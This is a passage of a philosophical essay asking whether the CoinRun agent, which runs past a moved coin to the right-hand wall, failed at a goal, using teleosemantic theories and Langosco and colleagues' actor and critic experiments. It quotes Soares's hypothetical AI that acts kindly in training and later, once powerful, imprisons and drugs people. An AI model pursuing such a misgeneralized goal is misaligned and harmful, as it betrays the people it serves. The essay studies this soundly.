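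These results make it hard to insist that one process has something special that the other lacks. But they can't show that training creates functions, because Frank's equation is so general. He derives it from the Price equation, which only divides change into parts and which *Direct From Darwin* calls "foundational, albeit tautological". An equation that holds for any change also holds for changes that give nothing a function.

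### The goal of the whole agent

Even if the network's weights have functions, the agent might have no goal, just as a heart has a function but no goal. Butlin explains the difference between functions and goals by comparing two ways of training. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. After each picture, the training process supplied the correct label and adjusted the weights to make that label more likely. AlexNet's answers had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, an agent's moves affect what it meets next, and learning takes this into account by crediting early moves for later reward.

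Butlin thinks a reinforcement learner has a goal because we can explain its moves by what they tend to contribute to reward over a whole episode. The whole system goes through the episode, so we attribute the goal of greater reward to the whole system. In AlexNet, by contrast, we can explain single features by their effects. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin similarly argues that reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He thinks only systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead can act for reasons, and the CoinRun agent's training method doesn't supply such a model.

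On this account, whether a system has a goal depends on how it learned. Researchers normally freeze the weights before a test, so the CoinRun agent learned nothing on the levels with a moved coin. According to Butlin, it still had its goal because its moves resulted from the right kind of learning. Suppose someone trained a second network to copy the agent's moves by giving it the correct move for every screen, as AlexNet's trainers gave it the correct label for every image. The copy would run past the same coins, but it would not be an agent and would have no goal to fail at.

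Butlin notes that an agent can have a goal in his sense without having it in mind when it acts, and without its behaviour being what psychologists call goal-directed, as opposed to habitual. The CoinRun agent may therefore run right out of something like habit and still have a goal. When it ends up at the right-hand wall with no reward, it has done badly by the standard its learning set, whether or not anything in the network represents that standard.

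However, this account gives every reinforcement learner the goal of greater reward, so any agent that scores badly fails at its goal. An agent that falls into a pit fails in the same way as one that runs competently past the coin. The account also leaves open whether the CoinRun agent's goal had anything to do with coins in particular. To show that it did, the argument has to distinguish the coin from the other things that were present whenever the agent received reward.

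### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* from selection *for*, and illustrated the difference with a toy. Luque (2016), in *From Toys to Games*, describes the toy as a container with four platforms inside. Each platform has holes, which are narrower on the lower platforms. Someone puts in balls of different sizes and colours and shakes the container. Only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and they are all green. The toy has selected balls that are both small and green, but they got through because they were small, so there was selection *of* green balls and selection *for* smallness.

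*Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) distinguishes selection of a trait from selection for a trait in living things. There is selection of a trait if the individuals that have it are fitter on average than those that lack it. There is selection for a trait only if having it *causes* individuals to survive and reproduce better. If two traits always occur together, selection of one is also selection of the other, but it may be that only one of them causes the difference in fitness.

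Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini denied that natural selection could respond to this difference. They argued that if every heart both pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, there is no fact about which of these hearts were selected for, because natural selection has no mind to prefer one. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that the difference is an ordinary causal one. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept that we can find out whether whisky or ice makes people tipsy by serving whisky without ice, then ice in plain water. In the same way, a biologist could muffle the noise of a heart that still pumped, or stop the pumping and leave the noise, and the causal difference this revealed would not depend on any mind.

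CoinRun allows a cleaner experiment than a heart does, because the cause of the reward is written into the game. Touching the coin earns 10 wherever the coin is. On the test levels, an agent can get the reward by touching a coin far from the right-hand wall, but it gets nothing for jumping against the wall for the rest of the episode. In training, the coin was always near the wall, so the two goals coincided, but only touching the coin caused the reward.

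Strictly speaking, the trait that training strengthened was the agent's tendency to run right and jump over things, not touching the coin or touching the wall. By Sober's definition, a trait is an adaptation for doing something if it spread because there was selection for it, and there was selection for it because it caused that thing to happen. Running right was therefore an adaptation for touching the coin, because it led to reward by taking the agent to the coin. The case for the coin over the wall is stronger than the case for the coin over the right-hand part of the level, because the agent had to reach that part before it could touch the coin.

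Luque objects that natural selection, unlike the toy, isn't always a filter. If a few birds land on a rich island and one pair digests food twice as fast, that pair's descendants will spread even though no other bird dies early or fails to breed. He replaces the toy with a computer game in which blue balls make two copies of themselves each generation and red balls make one. All the balls are the same size, so there is selection for being blue and none for size. The distinction still holds without a filter, which is useful because training doesn't filter finished networks either.

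### What a desire has the function of producing

On Papineau's theory, this causal history determines the content of a desire. He thinks that a desire is a mechanism with the biological function of producing a certain result, and that this result is what the desire is for. For example, a desire for water has the function of getting water into the body. Once the person drinks some, the desire has fulfilled its function, even if the person's stomach is malfunctioning and the water does them no good. Papineau includes only the result specific to the desire in its content, not the further benefits that usually follow. He thinks that learning can also give a desire its function, since evolution didn't prepare anyone to want a new iPhone.

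Suppose some state inside the CoinRun agent drives it to run. Training favoured that state because running led to contact with a coin, so the state's content is contact with a coin. When the agent ends up against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, it has failed to reach its goal. On some test levels the coin lies in the agent's path, and the agent collects it anyway. Papineau has a similar case, in which a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and comes across a pool on the way. The monkey's desire is satisfied, but only by luck, because its belief about the stream was false. An agent that bumps into a coin on its way to the wall would be like the monkey, although the agent may have nothing that counts as a belief.

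It may seem odd that an agent could have a goal about coins if, as Trinh and colleagues suspect, nothing in its network detects them. Paul Pietroski raises this kind of worry with an invented species, the kimu. Their one predator, the snorf, hunts at dawn and is bad at climbing hills. A mutation makes one kimu notice and approach red things. It climbs hills at dawn to see the red sunrise, so the snorf don't catch it, and the trait spreads. Pietroski thinks the state that moves a kimu is obviously about redness, since no kimu can recognize a snorf.

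Papineau disagrees. He argues that the state means something like "free of snorf", because approaching red things helps the kimu only when it takes them away from the snorf. He thinks that people who find this absurd are imagining a creature with general eyesight, which could also use the sight of red to find apples or avoid blood. He agrees that the state could well be about red if the kimu had such eyesight, but a state that only ever sends the animal up hills at dawn could reasonably be about the safety the hills provide.

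The CoinRun agent resembles the simpler kimu. It has learned one game, and in training, running right was useful only for getting coins. If Papineau is right about the kimu, the agent can have the coin as its goal even though it can't see the coin. Those who side with Pietroski will say that the agent's goal has to be something it can detect.

The agent may also lack desires altogether. Papineau doubts that frogs have them, because separate channels of information guide a frog's tongue, its path round obstacles and its jumps away from threats, and nothing brings these together in a decision. He still thinks that the frog's prey-catching system has the function of catching insects. If the CoinRun agent is no more sophisticated than a frog, the argument will show that its running has the function of getting coins, but calling that function the agent's own goal relies on Butlin's account or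 something like it.

### Failing without malfunctioning

If the agent did fail to achieve the purpose of its running, it failed because one of its Normal conditions was missing, not because it was broken. Millikan capitalizes "Normal" because these conditions need not be usual. Sperm rarely meet an egg, but the presence of an egg is a Normal condition because we can't explain how any sperm ever fertilized one without mentioning it.

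To explain how running right got coins in training, we have to mention ground the character could run on, monsters it could jump over, and a coin at the right-hand end. The test levels had the ground and the monsters but no coin at the right-hand end, so on this argument the agent resembles the sound heart with a blocked artery.

A real malfunction would involve damage to the network itself. If an error corrupted some of the weights when the researchers saved them to disk, the agent might run into monsters that it used to jump over, or stand still at the start. It would do so on the original levels too, and moving the coin would not fix it. The actual agent needs no repair, because it collects the coin again once the coin is back at the right-hand end.

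A capability failure can happen without a malfunction. For example, an undamaged agent may die on a hard training level because it never learned to clear that kind of jump.

Karen Neander's *Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning* (1995) both helps and threatens this part of the argument. Neander assumed that a trait in a healthy animal doesn't malfunction merely because the environment is unhelpful. That supports the claim that the CoinRun agent, which is as healthy as it ever was, did not malfunction. But she used the same assumption to argue that the state that triggers a frog's tongue is about small, black things and not about flies. A healthy frog will snap at a passing speck of mud, and she reasoned that since the frog isn't malfunctioning, it isn't misrepresenting anything.

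By the same reasoning, the CoinRun agent's goal would be to reach the right-hand end of the level. The agent is intact, so it made no error, and its goal must be something it achieved. Papineau rejects Neander's assumption that every error requires a malfunction. He thinks the frog's state is about flying insects, because snapping at mud never did any frog any good, and that a healthy frog makes an error when it snaps at a passing speck of mud. So anyone who argues that the CoinRun agent failed has to accept that the agent isn't malfunctioning and hold, like Papineau, that it can still make an error.

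People often make errors of this kind. Someone with perfect eyesight can mistake a wax apple for a real one, and their belief is false although nothing in them is broken. It is less clear that the point extends to something as simple as a frog or a CoinRun agent. The philosopher Josefa Toribio's term "mindless misrepresentation" would fit these simpler systems. It covers cases in which a system isn't malfunctioning but can't be held responsible for the error. She contrasts it with "cognitive error", which is misrepresentation in a fuller sense.

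The learning rule gives some reason to call the test run a failure. Suppose the researchers had gone on training the agent on levels with a moved coin, and that the one-weight agent, with a 0.71 probability of going right, has come to expect a reward of 10. It goes right, misses the coin and gets 0. The rule now multiplies by 0 − 10 instead of by 10, so the weight falls by about 0.29 and the probability of going right drops to about 0.64. The same process that built the habit of going right would start to weaken it. If the agent's running were for reaching the right-hand end, it is hard to see why a run that got there should weaken the habit.

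This shows how the training process would treat the run, but not that the agent, with its weights frozen, was getting anything wrong at the time. An owner who changes her mind about a trick can train her dog out of it even if the dog performed it perfectly.

### Whose standard the "mis" expresses

The word "misgeneralization" implies that the agent generalized wrongly, which seems to decide the question in advance. Nate Soares, a researcher in AI safety, objects to it in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*. He describes two AIs that tell people jokes and buy them flowers during training. One cares about making people happy, but its concept of happiness differs from ours in extreme cases, and once it has the power it locks people in cells and fills them with opiates. The other never cared about happiness and had several other aims, such as getting energy and memory, whose balance happened to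 produce kind behavior in training but not afterwards.

Soares thinks the word "misgeneralization" is misleading for both AIs, and more so for the one with the mixture of aims. He compares that AI with primates, which evolved under selection for leaving descendants and then invented condoms once they were clever enough. They didn't take a concept of reproductive fitness and extend it wrongly to new circumstances. They had no such concept, or only shreds of it, and fitness wasn't what they were trying to achieve. He also wants to distinguish an AI's understanding of what people mean from its caring about it, a distinction the single word makes easy to miss.

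Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that Soares was reading too much into the term. Byrnes uses "generalization" neutrally, to mean whatever an agent does in situations other than those in which it was rewarded, whether or not it mentally extends a concept. The "mis" means that the behavior is wrong by the programmer's standard, just as a programmer says her software did the wrong thing when she wanted it to do X and it did Y.

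A commenter who agreed with Byrnes about the meaning still thought the word unhelpful, because it suggests that there is a natural, correct way to generalize. They proposed "malgeneralization" for an outcome that somebody merely dislikes, but then worried that people would read it as short for "malicious generalization". Another commenter used CoinRun to defend the existing word. In training, we could describe the agent as trying to get the coin, reach the right-hand end or maximize reward. Moving the coin shows that the first description doesn't predict the agent's behaviour everywhere. On this view, the goal that misgeneralizes is the one an observer ascribes to the agent to predict its behaviour, and the word doesn't imply anything about a goal inside the agent.

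Byrnes's reading fits Langosco and colleagues' definition. It also means that the programmer's standard can differ from the one that selection created. Suppose the programmer wanted the agent to collect coins, but a typing error in the game's code gave the reward of 10 for touching the right-hand wall instead. The trained agent runs to the wall and ignores a coin that someone has moved. It has done the wrong thing by the programmer's standard, but it has done exactly what earned the reward in training, so by the teleosemantic argument it would have succeeded.

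In the real CoinRun there was no such error. The designers wanted the agent to reach the coin, and reaching the coin was what produced the reward, so the two standards are easy to confuse. Someone who says that the agent misgeneralized, in Byrnes's sense, has only compared it with what its designers wanted. To say that it failed by a standard of its own, they need the longer argument from selection, including the disputed step from what the running was selected for to what the agent's goal is about.

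## The case that the agent succeeds at a different goal

The argument that the CoinRun agent failed assumes that its goal is about whatever caused its reward, even if the agent can't detect that cause. Paul Pietroski attacked a similar assumption in 1992 with his story of the kimu, who climb hills at dawn to see red and escape the snorf as a result. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, seeing red puts the kimu in a brain state, B, that they enjoy.

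Millikan's theory, like Papineau's, implies that B means something like "no snorf here", so nothing in a kimu's brain is about red. Pietroski thinks this badly misdescribes kimus' minds.

He suggests planting a red flag in a crowd of snorf as a test, and expects the kimu to hurry over to it. On his description, they want to see something red and they succeed, with fatal results. On Millikan's, they are mistaken, because B means "no snorf here" and has led them into a crowd of snorf.

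The researchers who moved the coin in CoinRun ran much the same test. Red things used to come with safety for the kimu until the flag separated the two, and the right-hand end of the level used to come with a coin until the researchers moved it. The kimu and the agent both go for the thing they respond to and miss the benefit. If the kimu succeed in finding something red, then the CoinRun agent succeeds in reaching the right-hand end, and the coin is only something that its designers wanted and its training rewarded.

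### Could the goal still be the coin?

Millikan accepts that her theory has this consequence for the kimu. She distinguishes the property that a state represents from the property that causes it. A tortoise can think "chow this way", she says, even though nutritional value is invisible and so can't cause a perception. By the same reasoning, the sight of open ground could cause a state in the CoinRun agent that is about the coin. But the coin, unlike nutritional value, is visible on the screen, so the network could have learned to detect it.

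The philosopher Carolyn Price, whose theory is similar, defends Millikan's reading because it makes better sense of what the kimu do. She thinks that we ascribe beliefs and desires to show behaviour as reasonable, and that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. One could answer that people often climb hills to see things, such as the sunrise. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that Price's reading leaves the dash to the flag without a reasonable explanation, unless we say that the kimu cannot represent snorf correctly when the snorf are near something red.

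CoinRun presents the same trade-off. A desire for coins makes sense of the agent's running, but it explains the test runs only if we also assume that the agent has a false belief or can't see the coin. A desire to reach the right-hand end explains them without either assumption, though it is an odd thing to want. The oddness matters less than it would with a person, because we know how training could have produced that desire.

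The right goal to ascribe may also depend on what the ascription is for. Neander and Peter Schulte have argued that Millikan's theory gives the wrong contents for the science of vision, in which animals represent the surface features of things before any deeper property that affects their survival. Someone explaining how the CoinRun network processes a picture would similarly want to talk about walls, gaps and monsters, but would have to mention the coin to explain why the network developed as it did.

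Rountree (1997), in *The Plausibility of Teleological Content Ascriptions*, doubts that the kimu example can settle anything. Rountree argues that the kimu are simple creatures and that we don't have Pietroski's intuition about comparable real organisms, so the example works only if we imagine a cleverer species. Rountree adds that a cleverer species with the right history would be unlikely to evolve, and that our intuitions about it would be unreliable. The point about evolution is weaker for AI, because a designer can give a sophisticated agent almost any training history. But the CoinRun agent is simple, and people who feel sure that it wants to go right may be imagining a person playing the game.

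### What a state can be selected to respond to

Neander's later theory offers a reason for siding with Pietroski that doesn't rely on intuitions about strange animals. A system responds to something, in her sense, when that thing causes the system to do something else. If evolution favoured a visual system partly because red things put it into a certain state, then the system has the function of going into that state in response to red, and the state is about red. (A further clause of the theory deals with nearer causes, such as the light that reaches the eye.)

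Evolution can't select a system for a sensitivity the system never had. A frog's visual system reacts to small, dark, moving things but not to their nutritional value, so evolution can't have selected it for reacting to nutritional value, even though nutrition is the reason that snapping at small, dark things benefited frogs. Similarly, no kimu's visual system ever reacted to the absence of snorf, so B is about red.

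This leaves some room for error, though less than Millikan's theory does. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a relay station in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs. Its state misrepresents, because the state's function isn't to respond to things like hands. A kimu is in error whenever something that isn't red sets off B.

In CoinRun, training could only strengthen responses that the network made. If the coin made no difference to the network's states, training can't have selected any of those states for responding to the coin, and on Neander's theory none of them is about the coin. The running could still have persisted because it led to coins, as the frog's snapping persisted because it led to nutrition, but the network's states would be about the walls and gaps that triggered them.

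But Neander proposed this as a theory of sensory and perceptual states, and a goal is neither. Someone can want chocolate when there is none in the house to cause the desire. Millikan makes a similar point about thoughts of tomorrow, which tomorrow can't cause. To reach a conclusion about goals, we need the further premise that an agent can want only what it can represent. That seems reasonable for an agent as limited as this one. A person can want a house she has never seen because she can describe it, but nothing suggests that the CoinRun network can describe a coin it doesn't detect.

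Some philosophers reject the causal requirement even for perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Todd Ganson's argument that we see how far away things are partly through cues that correlate with distance but have no causal relation to it. He says Neander's theory can't explain how the resulting states are about distance. If correlation is enough, the coin could again be what the agent's state is about. Throughout training, the end wall always had a coin beside it, so a state caused by seeing the wall also carried information about the coin.

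Withrington's account of animal signals combines the two approaches. On this account, a signal's content comes from the benefit of responding to it, but whatever the signal represents must also help cause the sender to produce it. Nothing obvious meets both conditions for B, because red causes it and the absence of snorf makes it useful. The CoinRun agent has the same problem if its network doesn't detect the coin. In that case, the coin supplied the benefit but something else caused the moves, so a combined theory might give the agent neither goal.

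### What the trained network responded to

How strongly Neander's requirement counts against the coin depends on whether the network responds to the coin at all. Langosco and colleagues investigated this by examining the two parts of their agent separately. The actor is the policy, which chooses the moves. The critic outputs one number for each screen, an estimate of the reward still to come. During training, the learning rule subtracts this estimate, the expected reward, from what the actor earned. The two parts share a convolutional network, a set of layers that turns pixels into visual features, and each has further layers of its own.

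The critic's estimate discounts later reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a coin that the agent is certain to touch in 100 steps is worth 10 × 0.999^100, or about 9.05, and one that it is certain to touch in ten steps is worth about 9.90. An accurate critic should also raise its estimate as the character gets past monsters that might have killed it. In training, its estimates should therefore have been highest at the right-hand end, whether they depended on the coin or on the end of the level.

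The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage.

The researchers also made attribution maps, which show how much the critic's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, and occasionally picked out the coin, enemies and buzzsaws. The researchers considered only the size of the effects, because it was hard to tell from a map whether something raised or lowered the critic's estimate. Even buzzsaws sometimes appeared to raise it. They concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

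Both of these results concern the critic, which doesn't choose the moves. The main evidence that the actor ignores the coin is that the agent so often runs past it. But the agent missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, which may indicate a faint response. Trinh and colleagues suspected that the network doesn't represent the coin at all, but they studied different CoinRun agents. It is therefore fair to say that the agent barely responds to the coin, but this isn't enough to rule the coin out under Neander's requirement, because training might have begun to strengthen that weak response.

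To test the actor, the researchers made levels in which the character could pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest estimate when the character was just to the left of the wall, where the coin had been in training. If the actor had followed the critic's estimates, it would have stopped there, or come back after going through. Instead, it went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. An agent with a 5% chance of stopping at each wall would pass through 114 in a row only about three times in a thousand.

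Langosco and colleagues concluded that the critic's proxy was the wall, while the actor's was moving right, which they called a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The critic could shape the actor only in situations that came up during training. The coin was beside the wall, and touching the coin ended the level, so the agent never got past the wall in training. Up to that point, moving right would have scored well with the critic.

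Running through the wall doesn't quite prove that the actor wasn't heading for it, since a sprinter also runs past the finishing line. But the sprinter then slows down and stops, while the actor kept moving right.

### Which part has the goal?

If the agent succeeded at a different goal, it should be possible to say which one. The critic's estimates suggest the goal is reaching the wall, but the actor's moves suggest it is going right, wherever that leads.

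The critic's output is more like a belief than a desire, because the critic is trained to predict reward accurately. It looks like a natural place for a goal because it rates some situations above others, but someone who forecasts rain for Saturday needn't want it to rain. The critic also has no influence on the agent's moves after training, so deleting it before the test would not change how the agent behaves.

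Philosophers who explain representation in terms of information have to distinguish cases where the information helps explain something from cases where it is, as *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* puts it, "simply along for the ride". The critic's response to the wall had an explanatory role during training, because it affected the actor, but it has none in the test runs.

The actor has the better claim because it chooses the moves, but it chooses them without any memory. Langosco and colleagues left out the recurrent parts that would let the network carry information from one step to the next, and they gave it a single frame at a time. The actor therefore can't decide on a destination and remember it, and has to work out each move from the current frame. It could still have a goal, just as a player with severe amnesia could play a good game of chess by studying the board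 before each move. But any goal must be either recoverable from every frame or fixed in the weights.

The actor may have what Millikan calls a "pushmi-pullyu" representation, which both describes how things are and directs what to do. A single state in the actor could mean both "clear ground on the right" and "run", so the actor would need no separate desire as a reason to run.

Millikan's theory could give the features shared by the actor and critic a single content involving the coin, even though the two disagree at a permeable wall. On her theory, a state's content comes largely from the part of the system that uses the state, which she calls its consumer. The shared features have two consumers, the actor's layers and the critic's. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises a similar issue for the frog, whose muscles, digestion and circulation all depend on the same visual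 signal. Whether this makes the signal ambiguous depends on whether the consumers have different Normal conditions. In CoinRun, the conditions were the same, since the critic's high estimates were correct and the actor's moves earned reward because there was a coin at the right-hand end.

### Pursuing a goal or acting from habit

The claim that the agent pursued another goal implies that it pursued some goal, and the permeable wall makes this harder to establish. "Reach the right-hand end" has a clear success condition. Any step to the right satisfies "move right", so an agent could hardly fail at that while moving. "Get as far right as possible" is a better candidate, since an agent that dies halfway through the level does worse by that standard than one that reaches the end.

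Shea's requirement that an outcome be robust is so easy to meet that meeting it doesn't show the agent has such a goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a plant that closes its flowers when either the temperature or the light changes, which is enough for a minimal degree of robustness.

A more demanding test would be whether the agent can reach the same place from many starting points. CoinRun characters always start on the left, so even a simple policy of moving right and jumping can get far without tracking where the end is. Suppose the character instead started in the middle of a level, and the only route to the right-hand end first went left. An agent aiming for the end would go left, while one with a fixed tendency to move right would get stuck against the first wall.

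Shea also requires that selection, learning or a contribution to survival has stabilized the outcome, and that the system produces it using internal components that are usefully related to the environment. The reward stabilized both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, because the two always came together in training. The internal components could show whether the agent was aiming for the end or only tended to move right. A component that varied with the distance to the end and affected the agent's moves would support the claim that it was aiming for the end. If the network responded only to obstacles just ahead, that would explain the jumping, and the movement to the right could be just a fixed bias in the output.

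Two of Langosco and colleagues' other experiments make a stronger case for a different goal. In the first, the agent was a mouse in a maze, and the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Routes through a maze turn in all directions, so a fixed tendency to move up and right wouldn't reliably lead to the corner. The mouse also kept using the corner as a proxy when the cheese in training was scattered over a small region around it. This changed only when the region was fairly large.

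In the second, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one of the keys it had collected. There were twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the pictures of keys at the top of the screen, which showed what it was already carrying. This is the closest of the experiments to Pietroski's flag. The agent went after the pictures because they looked like keys, although they could never have opened a chest.

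Competent behaviour can be habitual, like that of the woman who drove without error to her firm's old office. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, distinguish goals from desires, which may not affect what someone does, and from habits, which may continue when they are no longer rational. A goal can override such tendencies, and it combines with other goals and new knowledge. For example, someone who wants to run the Boston marathon without getting injured will start to stretch regularly when she learns that it prevents injuries.

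Psychologists use this last feature to tell goals from habits. In one test, an experimenter moves the water in a maze to a new place. If a rat needs only minimal training to stop going to the old place, psychologists take this as evidence that it represents the water as a goal. Moving the coin is nearly the same test, and the CoinRun agent kept going to the old place, so its behavior seems to be a habit. This counts against the claim that the agent was pursuing the coin, but it doesn't support the claim that it was pursuing the right-hand end.

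The comparison is unfair to the agent because the rat can find out that the water has moved, whereas the agent wasn't learning during the test and had no memory. The sphere-visiting agent that Shah and colleagues trained is closer to the rat because it could observe its reward falling, yet it kept following its partner in the wrong order.

A fair test of whether the right-hand end is a goal would make going there pointless, let the agent learn this, and check whether it stopped. But the CoinRun agent can learn this only through more training, which changes its policy directly. It has no separate knowledge of the level that could change while its goal stayed the same. If Abel and Ho are right that goals combine with knowledge, an agent like this lacks the knowledge a goal would combine with.

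An example with a rat and three pieces of cheese shows the difference between combining goals and combining behaviours. In one situation the rat wants the big cheese and a small blue one, and in another it wants the big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes may send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. If it combines the goals first, it can plan a route that collects all three. An agent that has learned only behaviours can only combine the routes.

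Abel and Ho also separate a goal's form from its meaning, as linguists separate a sentence's grammar from its meaning. In reinforcement learning, the form is a set of reward numbers. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, because many sets of numbers lead to the same choices. Abel and Ho propose that the meaning is a ranking of policies, so a reward function expresses a goal by making some ways of behaving better than others. On this view, CoinRun's reward expresses a goal, but that goal belongs to the game. For the agent to have its own goal, something in the agent would have to rank policies. The critic comes closest, and its value estimates are highest at the place the agent leaves when it runs through the wall.

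### Whether the network represents anything

Anyone arguing about which goal the agent has assumes that some of the network's states are about something. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that teleosemantics can't establish this, because it applies to states that a system already uses to guide its behaviour in the right way. Teleosemantics can explain what such a state is about, but not how a system first came to have states of that kind. Wu doesn't object to selection, which doesn't require representation.

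Wu sets a fairly high standard for representation. A state must stand for some feature of the world, the rest of the system must use it in a way that is sensitive to what it is about, and the system must be able to get things wrong by a standard within its own organization. A network may have only statistical encodings, which compress patterns in its training data. These can be complicated and very useful, and Wu allows that some theories reasonably call them representations.

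The kimu meet much of this standard because Pietroski's story says that they enjoy red and go looking for it. We have to investigate whether the CoinRun network meets it. The actor uses the shared features, but we don't know whether it uses them as signs of walls and ledges or only as patterns that went along with successful moves. During training, the system has an internal standard of error, which is the difference between the reward that arrives and the critic's estimate. But that error concerns only the amount of reward, so it doesn't distinguish being wrong about coins from being wrong about walls.

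Wu's objection applies equally to the claim that the agent failed to get a coin it wanted, since that claim relies on teleosemantics to determine what the agent's goal was about. Defenders of teleosemantics can reply, as Wu accepts, that their theory is meant to explain what representations are about, not where they come from. But then they need an independent reason to think that the CoinRun network has representations.

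## Why the training history may fit several goals equally well

Even if the CoinRun network represents something, its training may not determine what the agent's goal is. Reaching the coin always coincided with reaching the right-hand end of the level. Touching the coin was also one step in a causal chain from the agent's moves to changes in its weights, and other steps in that chain could be the goal instead. Any goal can also be described more coarsely or more finely. Philosophers had already raised these problems about frogs, bacteria and people.

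### Goals that training never separated

Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, most of which are flies. Jerry Fodor asked what the state that triggers the snap is about. For the sake of argument, he assumed that where frogs live, all flies and only flies are small, dark, moving things. A frog that snaps at flies then eats exactly as well as one that snaps at small, dark, moving things, so natural selection can't have favoured either over the other. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, "fly", "frog food" and "small, dark, moving thing" all fit the frog's history, but they imply different things about when the frog makes a mistake. A frog that snaps at a passing airgun pellet has made a mistake if the state means "fly" or "frog food", but not if it means "small, dark, moving thing".

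Fodor, in *Against Darwinism*, traces the difficulty to the difference between selection *of* something and selection *for* it, which Sober illustrated with his toy. In Fodor's example, Granny breeds zinnias to sell at the market, and the plants that fetch the best prices happen to have elaborate roots. If buyers came to prefer plants with short roots, she would breed those instead. She is selecting for price, not for roots, because she intends to get a good price, whereas natural selection has no intentions.

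Fodor also considers whether laws of nature, rather than intentions like Granny's, could determine which trait was selected for. A law that fly-snappers outcompete speck-snappers would determine what would happen where most of the specks were pellets. He doubts that such laws exist, because whether a trait helps depends on everything else about the animal and its surroundings. Being green hides an animal only against a green background, and a good disguise may hide it from mates as well as predators. He concludes that neither intentions nor laws could make it true that natural selection selected frogs for catching flies and not for catching specks.

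*Darwin and Disjunction* replies that a state counts as the solution to a selection problem only under some descriptions, and that biologists who study foraging could not state their generalizations otherwise. For example, "it catches food" describes a solution to a frog's problem of getting enough to eat, but "it catches specks" does not. But Fodor points out that what counts as an animal's problem also depends on how we describe it.

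Two agents could master CoinRun's training levels while pursuing different goals. One, the coin-seeker, goes to the coin wherever it is, and the other, the right-runner, goes to the right-hand end and ignores coins. Both earn 10 in every training level. Training adjusts an agent's weights according to the difference between the reward and the critic's prediction, which is 0 once the agent always earns 10 and the critic predicts 10. The reward then pushes neither the right-runner towards coins nor the coin-seeker away from them, and more training of the same kind would not change this.

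Suppose instead that a fraction e of the levels have a coin in a random place, and that the right-runner bumps into such a coin by accident with probability q. If neither agent ever dies, their rewards are as follows.

| Agent | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Average over all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-seeker | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Right-runner | 10 | 10q | 10 − 10e(1 − q) |

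The gap between the averages is 10e(1 − q). If 2% of levels have random coins (e = 0.02) and the right-runner hits half of those coins (q = 0.5, an invented figure), the gap is 10 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.1. That is 1% of the possible reward, the same amount an otherwise perfect agent would lose by dying in one level in a hundred.

A gap this small can still have a large effect, because training corrects the agent after individual runs. When the right-runner misses a coin, it gets 0 where the critic predicted 10, and the learning rule makes the moves that led there less likely. With these numbers, that would happen about 1,000 times in 100,000 levels, which may be why placing the coin at random in 2% of levels helped so much in CoinRun. But the gap shrinks in proportion to e, and it is zero when e is 0, as it was for the original agent. A theorem by Abdel Sadek and colleagues generalizes this calculation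 to other pairs of goals. It shows that if the levels that separate two goals are rare enough, training can stop at a policy that pursues the wrong one.

Those who say that the agent failed reply that the coin, not the right-hand end, caused the reward. Fodor's own text gives this reply some support. In a note on Sober's sorting toy, he imagines a version with round holes in which all the round pebbles are red, and he grants that it sorts by shape, not colour, because of how it works. CoinRun is more like this machine than like the frog's evolution, since anyone can read the rule that gives a reward of 10 for touching the coin. Fodor also remarks that natural selection, unlike a scientist in a laboratory, can't separate properties that occur together. Game designers can do so by moving the coin. So there is a fact about what CoinRun's reward was for.

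However, that fact applies equally to both imaginary agents, since each earned its reward by touching coins. If the cause of the reward determines the goal, the coin-seeker and the right-runner have the same goal, and the right-runner is just bad at pursuing it when the coin moves. That answer is determinate, but it gives the same goal to two agents that would behave differently on the first level with a moved coin. To explain that difference, we need facts about the agents that the reward did not determine. Similarly, Granny's intentions make it true that she selected her zinnias for price, but they don't give the zinnias the goal of fetching a good price.

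The reply also works only when the candidates are separate things, like a coin and a wall. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to reach a randomly placed yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Excluding trials in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem, the mouse chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In training, the game had rewarded the mouse for reaching an object that was both yellow and a line. The object's colour and shape never contributed separately, so there is no answer to which of them caused the reward. The mouse's preference for yellow must have come from something else about the network or the mazes. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization only if the mouse was meant to collect lines.

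Fodor's objection therefore shows that the record of rewards doesn't determine which of two coextensive goals the agent acquired, but the agent may still have one and not the other. We can find out whether a particular network seeks coins or runs right by moving the coin and seeing what it does. Langosco and colleagues found the same behaviour when they repeated training from different random starting points, so the preference for running right wasn't a chance result. It came from the network's design, the training algorithm and the look of the levels. But knowing that an agent runs right doesn't tell us whether running right is a goal in itself or a poor method of getting coins.

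### Links in a causal chain

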